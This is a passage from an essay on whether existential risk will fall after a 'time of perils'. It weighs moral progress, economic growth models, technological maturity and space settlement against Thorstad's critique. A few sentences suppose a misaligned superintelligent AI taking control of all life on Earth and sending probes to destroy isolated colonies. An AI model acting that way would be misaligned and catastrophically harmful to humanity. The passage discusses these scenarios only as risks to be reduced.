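Thorstad accepts that one virtue, or several together, might be strong enough to end the danger, and says only that nobody has made the case in detail. History provides some evidence about how quickly moral change can happen and whether it lasts.

The abolition of slavery is a hopeful example. Slavery was thousands of years old and still legal in most of the world in 1780. Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in 1981. Legal abolition therefore took about two centuries, which would be fast enough for the shorter perilous periods in Thorstad's table. But progress was uneven. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated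 that about 50 million people were in forced labor or forced marriage in 2021.

A norm against slavery does a great deal of good even if only most people follow it, because every person freed is a gain. That level of compliance may do much less against engineered pathogens, since a single group that breaks the norm could cause the catastrophe. Safety depends on the worst-behaved people who can obtain such a weapon, and they might not change at all even if humanity became wiser on average.

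The evidence on war is harder to interpret. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, but large wars have always been rare and irregular. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

Arms control has achieved a lot but has since lost some of those gains. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, though the risk of nuclear war may not have fallen in proportion. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them.

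The best precedent for a very large fall in risk is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Sandberg lists among the cases of coordination that changed the whole world. Within a few decades, countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under this treaty. This hundredfold reduction in one danger required no general growth in wisdom. But few companies made the chemicals, substitutes soon became available, and a country gained no military advantage by cheating. None of these conditions clearly holds for AI or engineered pathogens.

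People have also tended to improve their institutions after something went wrong. Governments founded the United Nations after a world war, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Ord told Fitch that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe this way, since nobody would get a second try, and that it must find the political will without such examples. People can still learn something from near misses and smaller disasters, so existential risks differ from other dangers only in degree here. Even so, past progress probably overstates how well humanity will handle them.

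Moral progress and safety also do not always go together. A cautious dictatorship might avoid extinction for a very long time, and a kind and fair society might be careless with its laboratories. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, rejects the policy of caring only about existential risk. One possible justification it considers for that policy is a related assumption that a surviving society will very likely converge on something close to the best possible form. The wisdom argument does not depend on this assumption. It requires people to become much better at avoiding catastrophe, which they could do while still disagreeing about what a good society is.

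### What lasting safety would take

Ord has said more about the goal than Thorstad's criticism suggests. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA 2020) collects the main passages on it from *The Precipice*. Existential security is Ord's term for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity must deal with the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards, mainly by changing its norms and institutions. Ord thinks people need not foresee every future danger, as long as they manage new ones well from the start or avoid them altogether.

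He also explains how risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort. A better understanding of existential risk, or an institution that manages it, can help in many later centuries as well as this one. In his example, risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. Humanity would then have just over a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last only about a hundred centuries on average.

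This weakens Thorstad's requirement that risk be very low once the perilous period ends. If Ord's schedule follows two centuries of 20% risk in Thorstad's model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 145v, even counting only the first ten thousand centuries after the perilous period. The same cut is worth 1.6v if risk stays at 1% per century after that period.

However, the schedule starts at 1%, and Ord's example does not show how humanity gets there from one in six. His Long Reflection, a calm period in which people would work out what to do with their future, cannot supply the necessary wisdom because it comes only after humanity is safe. Risk must also keep falling for millennia, taking about 22 centuries to go from 1% to 0.1% and as long again to reach 0.01%. If it stopped falling after ten centuries and stayed at about 0.35%, the 10% cut would be worth only about 4.5v. Unless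 AI makes institutions permanent, as some longtermists expect, people would have to maintain and improve these safeguards for longer than almost any institution has existed.

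## Wealth, safety spending and technological maturity

Other explanations for a fall in risk depend less on human character. One is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer, even if they stay as selfish and impatient as they are now. Another is that humanity will eventually run out of dangerous things to invent, so that new threats stop arriving and defenses catch up.

### Growing rich enough to be careful

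A Kuznets curve describes something that first rises and then falls as a society grows richer. The economist Simon Kuznets applied it to inequality, and in the 1990s other economists applied it to pollution. Poor countries put up with dirty air in order to industrialize, then pay to clean it up once they are rich. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that existential risk may follow the same curve. On this view, people today are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

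In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, society divides its workers and researchers between two sectors. One makes consumer goods and the other makes safety, such as disease monitoring or secure laboratories. Each sector's output grows with its workforce and its technology. The hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, is

δ_t = δ·C_t^ε·H_t^(−β)

Here C_t is the output of consumer goods at time t, H_t is the output of safety, and δ is a constant. Doubling consumption multiplies the risk by 2^ε, and doubling safety divides it by 2^β.

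If both exponents are 1, workers are equally productive in both sectors, and 1% of them work on safety, then raising that share to 50% would cut the risk about a hundredfold. A two-hundredfold cut, enough to bring 20% per century down to 0.1%, would take about two-thirds of the workforce, and a two-thousandfold cut would take about 95%. Better safety technology could reduce the share of workers needed, but better consumer technology would raise the risk again.

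A society might accept such a large shift as it grows richer because each further increase in consumption adds less to people's well-being, so giving some up hurts less. People's lives also become better, so they have more to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety", in which a wealthy society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

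Risk falls only under some conditions. If ε is larger than β, an economy that doubles both outputs becomes more dangerous, and the shift toward safety has to more than offset this effect of size for risk to fall. Aschenbrenner concedes that catastrophe may be impossible to avert in the long run if the effect of size is large and the returns to research diminish rapidly. If the effect is modest and extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the best allocation of workers drives risk toward zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

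### How fast risk must fall

Risk can approach zero and still destroy humanity with certainty, if it falls too slowly. The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each century:

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

As long as no single century is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a rewritten version of the 2020 paper, states the same condition for risk that changes continuously. It defines cumulative risk, X, as the total area under the hazard curve, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X).

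The table compares three paths for risk, all starting at 20% in the first century. The letter k stands for the number of the century, so on the second path risk is 20% divided by 4 in the second century and by 9 in the third.

| Path of risk | Risk in the 10th century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every century | 0.04% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
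| Falls as 1/k² | 0.2% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Falls as 1/k | 2% | 54% | 34% | 0 |

The second path does better than the first because its risk drops faster at the start, from 20% to 5% in one century. On the third path, the risk in century 1,000 is only 0.02%, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit.

In the forum discussion of his working paper, Thorstad wrote that in most models, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if risk keeps declining indefinitely, exponentially or faster, and at a high enough rate. The second path shows that this condition is stronger than necessary. Risk on that path falls in proportion to 1/k², which is slower in the long run than any exponential decline, yet humanity still has a 70% chance of lasting forever.

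The astronomical value thesis does not require the sum of the risks to be finite. On the third path extinction is certain, but the expected number of centuries before it is infinite. If we count only the first 10,000 centuries and give each the same value v, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 163v on the first path, 176v on the second and 43v on the third. If risk stays at 20%, the same cut is worth 0.1v. A slow decline in risk can therefore preserve much of the value, if it starts soon and never stops.

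### What the later version changes

In the 2024 version, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop the two sectors. A single number, A_t, stands for the level of technology and also for the most that people could consume with it. Policy sets a fraction x_t between 0 and 1, and people actually consume A_t·x_t. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protective measures or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The hazard rate becomes

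δ_t = δ·A_t^α·x_t^β

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology raises risk directly, and sacrificing consumption for safety lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always reduce risk by holding its consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Without this assumption, a society in the model could survive only by letting its consumption fall to zero.

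The outcome then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1.5 and people become a hundred times richer, giving up 1% of their consumption reduces their well-being by only a tenth as much as it did before. If γ is 1, it reduces their well-being by the same amount as before. Under the best policy, risk eventually falls exponentially if γ is above 1, falls like the third path in the table if γ is exactly 1, and settles at a level above zero if γ is below 1. In this model, humanity can survive forever only if γ is above 1.

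Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 and cite several studies in support of a value above 1. But one of them, a 2006 paper by the economist Raj Chetty, gives a mean estimate of about 1. All such studies measure the choices of people with ordinary incomes, while the long-run result depends on how people thousands of times richer would behave.

The survival condition does not include the planner's discount rate, which measures how much less the planner cares about later years. Even a planner who discounts the future at 2% a year would eventually reduce risk fast enough to meet the condition. Civilization would therefore need much less of the patience that Ord hopes for.

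The paper also includes a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and has technology growing at 2% a year. In the simulation, the annual risk is about 0.1% today and peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever from now on. The model's constants were chosen partly to make risk start falling at about that time, so the date of the peak is not a finding.

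The simulation's results look less reassuring when stated in centuries than when plotted as a curve. They imply a risk of about 14% over the next century, not far below Ord's one in six. After the peak, risk takes about seven centuries to fall to 1% per century and about twelve to fall to 0.1%. By then technology has improved about 50 billionfold, and people consume less than a millionth of what it could provide, though they are thousands of times richer than at the peak.

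Even so, a decline this slow would be worth a great deal. The model leaves out natural risk, for which the paper cites an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. If natural risk is at that limit and every century has the same value, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 90v on the simulated path, slightly more than in Thorstad's model with five perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century.

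Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mainly interested in a different question, whether slowing technology down would make humanity safer. They conclude that faster progress across the board usually lowers cumulative risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes rich and careful sooner. The newest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) states this more cautiously: the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". These conclusions can hold only if risk is already on course to fall. They partly agree with Thorstad on whether it is. In slides for a January 2025 talk, they called the time of perils a claim "defended surprisingly little, for its importance".

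### Does technology or consumption create the danger?

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that the 2020 model wrongly treats consumption as the source of risk. Pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers grow with knowledge of machine learning and biology, however much people consume. Burning fuel to consume more does cause climate change, but that is not their main concern. Thorstad adds that technology cannot simply replace consumption in the risk equation, because technology is an input to production in the model, and results that Aschenbrenner proved about an output may not hold for an input.

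The later version largely meets this objection. It makes the hazard rate depend on technology and proves the results again for the new equation. In a footnote, the authors say they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism.

Part of the objection survives, because the new model uses one number for both how dangerous technology is and how rich it could make people, so danger can't grow unless potential wealth does too. A cheaper way to make a deadly virus would add a lot of danger but almost no wealth, and it wouldn't make anyone more willing to pay for safety. The model can represent this only with a larger α. If the hazard grows tenfold each time potential consumption doubles, α is about 3.3, and β must be larger still.

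Nobody has measured these exponents, or even established that the equation has the right form. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, replaced the 2020 equation with two they consider more conservative. In one, exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard rate by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the other, the hazard rate has a fixed upper limit. All these equations are guesses about dangers that have never caused an existential catastrophe, so a proof about one of them shows only that a fall in risk is possible.

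### Can people buy enough safety?

Thorstad's second objection is that money may not be able to buy safety, or that the safety it buys may bring new dangers. In his example of asteroids, more workers with today's technology could stockpile food, but full protection would require the ability to push a large asteroid off course. Anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it, and far more asteroids pass near Earth than will hit it. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned about this in 1994. Ord also thinks deflection research would be a bad idea, since the technology is likely to be used for military purposes and mining.

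This example hardly affects total risk, since humanity could go without asteroid deflection and still reach the bottom row of Thorstad's table. But the same problem arises with larger dangers. Researchers sometimes handle or create dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines. Many virologists think the influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

This objection still applies to the later model. It allows for bans as well as new inventions, so a society can decline to build a dangerous defense. But it also assumes that risk approaches zero as people give up more and more of their consumption. It includes any danger that no sacrifice can remove in the discount rate, along with natural risk, instead of in the hazard rate. If that danger is 1% per century, then post-peril risk is at least 1% per century, however rich people become.

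An appendix checks whether safety spending works, using estimates by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They estimate that well-chosen projects costing $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would remove about 5% of the risk for less than 0.1% of the world's consumption. To match these estimates, the model's β would have to be at least 87, but the simulation uses 2.

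Taken literally, a β of 87 would mean that giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the risk about 9,000-fold, which would end the perils at once. It is much more likely that the first precautions are cheap and later ones are expensive. The paper notes that the estimate does not show that β stays the same at every level of spending, and that the long-run path depends on what happens when people give up almost all consumption. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is a good reason to spend more now, but it is little evidence about whether risk can fall two-thousandfold.

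### Who would pay?

Thorstad's third objection is that the model describes what a society should do, and real societies don't act that way. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the expense to others, and short election cycles and cognitive biases add to the problem. He points out that pessimists themselves say the world spends far too little on reducing existential risk.

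The record on pollution supports him. American sulfur dioxide emissions, which mostly harm people near the source, have fallen by more than 90% since 1970. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990. But global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than 60% since 1990, even though the world has become much richer. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide than sulfur dioxide, because the harm falls on everyone.

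Current spending also looks far from the best policy, even for selfish people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. He concludes that spending 5% of GDP each year could be justified if the danger comes within the next two decades, depending partly on how well the spending works. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Five percent of world output would be several trillion dollars. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is far too low for their purposes, because it omits projects with other main goals and the income that people forgo because of regulation. But even a figure a hundred times larger, $10 billion,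 would be far below 5% of world output.

Jones's other, more hopeful example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Rich societies will make large sacrifices when a danger is visible and near, but an existential catastrophe may come without such warning.

The later version answers only part of this objection. It shows that impatience alone need not be fatal, but it still assumes a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone. It explicitly acknowledges this assumption and that bad enough policy could overturn its conclusions.

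Suppose, in their own model, that whoever sets policy counts only a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, as a government might if it cared only about its own 5% of the world's people. With the constants from the simulation, risk still follows a Kuznets curve, peaking and then declining, eventually at the same rate as before. But the peak comes about a century later and is about nine times as high, and the chance of surviving forever drops from 65% to roughly 2%.

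Rivalry between countries could do more damage than neglect of safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter argued that countries afraid of being conquered may keep spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Wealth makes it easier to pay for an arms race as well as for safety.

### When invention runs out

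The Kuznets argument depends on technology improving for a very long time. In the simulation, if technology stopped improving three centuries after the peak, risk would stay between 4% and 5% per century, and humanity would eventually die out. This seems to conflict with the other hope, that humanity will become safe once there is nothing important left to invent.

The conflict depends on where the danger comes from. In the main model, risk comes from having dangerous technologies (a state risk), so stopping at any level leaves a permanent danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study a version in which risk comes from developing them (a transition risk), as in an experiment that might go wrong. In that version, the hazard rate falls to zero as soon as development stops. The hope for safety at the end of invention therefore depends on most of the danger being transition risk.

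Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Humanity would then have reached technological maturity. No new weapon could take anyone by surprise, so defenders would face a fixed list of threats and could spend as many centuries as they liked preparing for them.

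The conjecture is plausible if there are a limited number of important things to discover. But it gives no date, and it applies to weapons as much as to cures. Attackers would also have unlimited time to learn the defenses.

Shulman described possible defenses in a reply to Thorstad that gave seven reasons to expect risk to approach zero. Wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters. Cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilization would stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would be able to survive the nuclear winter after it. Cheap local production would let industry regrow after a disaster without long supply chains. The other reasons are space settlement, AI that blocks hostile AI, and advanced technology that could keep policies stable, for example by having AI police enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of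 years.

Defense against pathogens is the most concrete of these and perhaps the most promising. A pathogen has to reach people physically, so clean air and good barriers could stop even those that nobody has identified yet. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases also protects against pathogens from many laboratories, and it costs no more as the number of laboratories grows.

Even if these defenses removed all risk from nature, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they would eliminate less than a fifth of the total by Ord's estimates. AI, unforeseen dangers and the other human-made risks would still add up to about 15% per century. Local production might help people recover from some of the unforeseen dangers. Shulman's case for reducing the rest depends mainly on AI and on policies that never lapse. His list gives good reasons to expect some dangers to shrink, but it cannot support a two-hundredfold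 fall without those two items.

### If attack stays cheaper than defense

Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, also gave the best-known reason to fear that continued technological development could end in catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it cannot un-invent a technology once it has been invented.

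His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Actual nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but this was lucky, because nobody knew it would be so before physicists worked out the details. If anyone could build a bomb in a kitchen from common materials, some people would, and cities could not survive for long.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives, including destructive ones. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis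 is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis does not directly imply an existential catastrophe.

Combined with the completion conjecture, it still undermines the hope that technological maturity will reduce risk. If humanity eventually draws every important ball, it will draw any black ones too. It could not draw another black ball once invention ended, but knowledge of those already drawn would remain a state risk for as long as people exist.

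This would not matter if defense eventually gained the advantage, as it sometimes does. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later. A small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader of equal size can slip through, but a large enough army can cover all of it. Software may likewise run out of flaws once defenders have good enough tools to find them.

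Defences against a new weapon may not catch up as technology matures. Eighty years after the invention of nuclear weapons, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and adding warheads is still generally cheaper than adding interceptors. Complicated things are also easier to wreck than to build or protect, and nobody has shown that this would change at technological maturity.

The number of people who could carry out an attack matters as much as the quality of the defenses. If 10 billion people each had the means to end civilization, keeping the total risk to 0.01% per century would require each person's chance of doing so to average no more than one in 100 trillion. If only a thousand groups had the means, each group's chance could be as high as one in 10 million. A mature civilization would therefore need near-perfect defenses or very tight control over who can use its most dangerous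 technologies.

Bostrom suggests two ways to get that control: extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and effective global governance. Either could reduce the risk of extinction while raising the risk of a permanent tyranny. Both would also have to keep working for as long as the dangerous knowledge lasted. Technological maturity then provides safety only together with something like Shulman's stable policies.

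### How far away is maturity?

The astronomical value thesis requires the perilous period to be short, so technological maturity would come too late to support it if it were many centuries away, even if it brought perfect safety. Nobody has a reliable estimate of when maturity will arrive. Growth at today's pace must stop within roughly a hundred centuries, but that limit is far too loose to show that the perilous period will be short. If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries.

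Recent trends in research suggest that the remaining discoveries could take a long time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in the United States has been halving about every thirteen years, so keeping growth steady takes ever more researchers. This could mean that humanity is nearing the limits of what it can discover, or equally that much remains and each step will be slower than the last unless AI takes over much of the research.

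Shulman describes the route to safety as the world "bouncing around" until it lands in some stable condition. Extinction is also a stable condition, so the outcome depends on whether humanity reaches safety or extinction first. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction each century and, if it survives the century, has some chance of becoming permanently safe. If that chance is 25%, humanity has even odds of eventually reaching safety. If it is only 1%, because technological maturity is still far off, the probability falls below 4%.

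## Space settlement

If people lived on many worlds, humanity might be safe even if it stayed as unwise as it is now and kept inventing dangerous things. A disaster that destroyed one settlement would leave the others, and the survivors could rebuild. In *Pale Blue Dot*, right after introducing the time of perils, Sagan concluded that every surviving civilization must become spacefaring for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive". SpaceX founder Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting a city on Mars. In *Space Case* (2025), an online exchange with a skeptic, an advocate of space settlement calls it the only long-run protection against almost all the existential risks humanity faces now and in the near future.

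### The insurance argument and its limit

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb sets out the reasoning in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023). A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people. Space settlements would be "catastrophe independent", meaning that a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in another. Settling space would therefore make it much less likely that any one event reaches everyone.

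Suppose there are five settlements, each with an independent 10% chance of ruin per century. The chance that all five fail in the same century is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times lower than the best case in Thorstad's table, and a sixth settlement would lower it to 1 in a million.

Survivors must also rebuild the settlements that fail. If they don't, the chance that all five have failed reaches 12% after ten centuries and 52% after twenty.

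The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. Suppose there is also a 1% chance per century of some cause that reaches every settlement at once. If c is the chance of this common cause, q is each settlement's own risk and n is the number of settlements, the total risk is

c + (1 − c)q^n

With five settlements, this comes to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or almost exactly 1%. The common cause makes extinction a thousand times more likely, and adding more settlements cannot bring the risk below 1%.

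So the argument depends mainly on how much of today's danger could reach every settlement. For a pessimist's 20% risk estimate to fall to 0.1%, settlers would have to survive at least 99.5% of the catastrophes that would otherwise end humanity. For it to fall to 0.01%, they would have to survive at least 99.95%.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) defends settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He points out that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits Earth about once in 100 million years. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so people who never left and never learned to deflect asteroids could expect about ten such impacts. This is a good reason to leave eventually,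 but the risk is only one in a million per century, which is far too small to explain why the next few centuries should be dangerous and later ones safe.

### Dangers that could follow the settlers

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that settlement could greatly reduce natural risk, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Settlement might also help with climate change. But even if it removed all risk from nature, climate change, other environmental damage and nuclear war, Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points.

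Most of the remaining risk comes from misaligned AI and engineered pathogens. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then fail against a few Martian colonists. He also doubts that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to Mars. He gives some probability to the settlers surviving such catastrophes, but the pessimist's argument requires them to survive almost every time.

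Ord largely agrees. In *The Precipice*, he writes that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are somewhat likely to spread from one planet to others. He thinks misaligned AI would probably reach all of them, as would vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He concludes that settlement alone cannot eliminate existential risk.

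The distance between stars might offer better protection. Ćirković argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilization spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another system. Thorstad replies that such a civilization is many millennia away, while the pessimist's argument depends on the perilous period being short.

His estimate of "many millennia" is a guess about engineering. At its present speed, the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years to travel the 4.2 light years to the nearest star. A ship traveling at 1% of the speed of light would take about four centuries. One reader of Thorstad's working paper thought people might spread beyond the solar system within five to ten centuries. Even on that timeline, at 20% risk per century, humanity would probably die out first.

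### More colonies and more warning

Several readers defended settlement in the forum discussion of the working paper. One argued that each colony could found another every century, so humanity would have 2^n settlements after n centuries, or sixteen after four. The commenter thought that about ten would be enough to make extinction extremely unlikely, except through a deliberate attack on all of them.

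Thorstad replied that this rate implies more than a million planets within twenty centuries, though even the nearest other star is over four light years away. The commenter answered that settlers could live on moons and asteroids or in artificial habitats, so the first few centuries of doubling would not require travel to other stars. This is a good answer about the number of settlements, but an attacker in the solar system could still reach all of them.

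Distance within the solar system could at least slow a pandemic. Thorstad conceded that Covid-19 might well never have reached Mars. With current rockets, the trip usually takes more than six months, so most infections would become apparent on the way. He was more worried about a virus that silently infected everyone on Earth and became deadly only later, since infected travelers could carry it to Mars before anyone noticed. The commenter replied that more colonies would give people more time to find and neutralize such a virus before it had spread everywhere. That seems right, though nobody knows how much time they would need, and HIV, for example, often causes no serious illness for about ten years.

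Another commenter argued that much of the danger from engineered pandemics comes from laboratory accidents, which settlement would probably prevent from killing everyone, since nobody would be trying to spread the pathogen to other planets. If accidents made up half of Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics, containing them all would reduce existential risk by about 1.7 percentage points. That is several times the reduction from protecting against nature, environmental damage and nuclear war, but total risk would still be about 15%.

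The defender of rapid settlement also thought that people overestimate humanity's ability to recover from disasters that leave survivors. If war had a 20% chance of destroying civilization this century, and survivors failed to rebuild in one case out of ten, the existential risk from war would be 2%, twenty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. A settlement elsewhere could preserve knowledge and industry and help survivors on Earth. Thorstad agreed that settlement could help a great deal with disasters short of extinction, but he was more confident that humanity would recover from them without it. The case for settlement is therefore stronger for people who fear permanent collapse than for pessimists who fear AI.

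The same commenter treated AI as a transition risk, since a safe superhuman AI could help defend people against later AIs. On that view, settlement would protect against a larger share of the remaining risk. Without AI, Ord's estimates add up to about 9%, and settlement would have to remove nearly 99% of that to bring total risk down to 0.1%. Much of the 9% comes from unforeseen dangers, and nobody knows how many of those would be confined to one planet.

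### Settlements that hide

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2024) argues that even misaligned AI might not reach everyone. An AI sent as information needs someone to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave to protect humanity from extinction. Many would avoid contact with other planets, and a few might have AI systems of their own to keep hostile ones out. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would need to survive for humanity to have a long future.

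A commenter objected that an AI trying to kill everyone could send automated probes, which need no receiver. A present-day spacecraft takes about ten years to reach Pluto, and settlements on other planets would be easier to destroy than life on Earth. Rendall replied that defenders might see an attack coming, and that an attacker would need a strange motive to go after isolated settlers. The commenter thought a motive was easy to imagine, since an AI that wanted to turn all available matter into computers would have the same reason to destroy a colony on Pluto as an isolated tribe on Earth.

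Rendall also suggests that some settlers might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time without it. This could happen only on a planet with breathable air, and Earth is the only one in the solar system. Settlers on Mars would soon suffocate without machines. An isolated colony would also have to make every spare part itself.

His argument shows that AI would not necessarily reach every settlement. But if hidden colonies had a 90% chance of surviving whatever killed everyone else, they would cut a 20% risk to 2%, still twice the level in the least favorable row of Thorstad's table. Cutting it to 0.1% would require a 99.5% chance of survival. Independent colonies could reach that figure together even if each was unreliable. If eight colonies each had a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them would fail is less than 1 in 250. But a single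 AI could use the same method against all eight, and then their failures would no longer be independent.

### Could settlement make humanity less safe?

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that settling the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation. In a fuller journal article the same year, Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would gradually become different species, with different cultures, politics and religions, and that no central government could keep the peace among them. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a state would live in constant fear of one another, and Torres expects the same of these civilizations. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reports that Torres therefore wants people to delay settlement for as long as possible.

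The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). According to a review in The Space Review, he puts settlement in the same category of danger as nuclear war and thinks people should not attempt it for at least several centuries, if ever.

How much of this applies to the near future depends partly on how far a government's control can extend. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. A radio signal reaches Mars in less than half an hour, and a ship can get there in roughly six months. One government could therefore probably rule both Earth and Mars, but not planets around different stars, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star.

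Ćirković argues that interstellar war would be very difficult. Attackers would have to bring everything with them, while defenders would have a whole planetary system's resources. Attackers who wanted raw materials could get them from billions of undefended stars instead. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy a galaxy, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would require turning the mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. He adds that people will probably become more diverse on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. His claim that future beings will leave aggression behind along with their biology is more speculative.

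These points count against wars of conquest, but an attacker who wants only to destroy a settlement would not need an army. A one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a 100-megaton bomb, twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. It could destroy a domed city, though not a planet. Any civilization that could travel between stars at that speed could build such a weapon.

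Rendall asks why distant settlements would bother to fight each other. He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have so little to do with each other. Deudney's argument is stronger for the solar system, which he compares to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Settlers there would be close enough to compete, and beams from powerful lasers could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth. People who moved asteroids for mining could also aim one at a rival.

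More settlements mean more backups but also more groups that could start a war or release something that reaches everyone. The table gives the total risk per century when each settlement has its own 10% risk of ruin. In the middle column, a shared disaster has a fixed 1% chance of destroying every settlement. In the last column, each settlement adds a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys them all.

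| Number of settlements | Common cause fixed at 1% | Each settlement adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

In the last column, humanity is safest with three settlements, and with a thousand it is in far more danger than on Earth alone. These numbers are only illustrative. The danger grows like this only if one settlement can destroy all the others, however far apart they are. Torres and Deudney have not shown that this is likely. Ćirković gives good reasons to doubt it for settlements around different stars, but those reasons are weaker within the solar system, where people would have to settle first.

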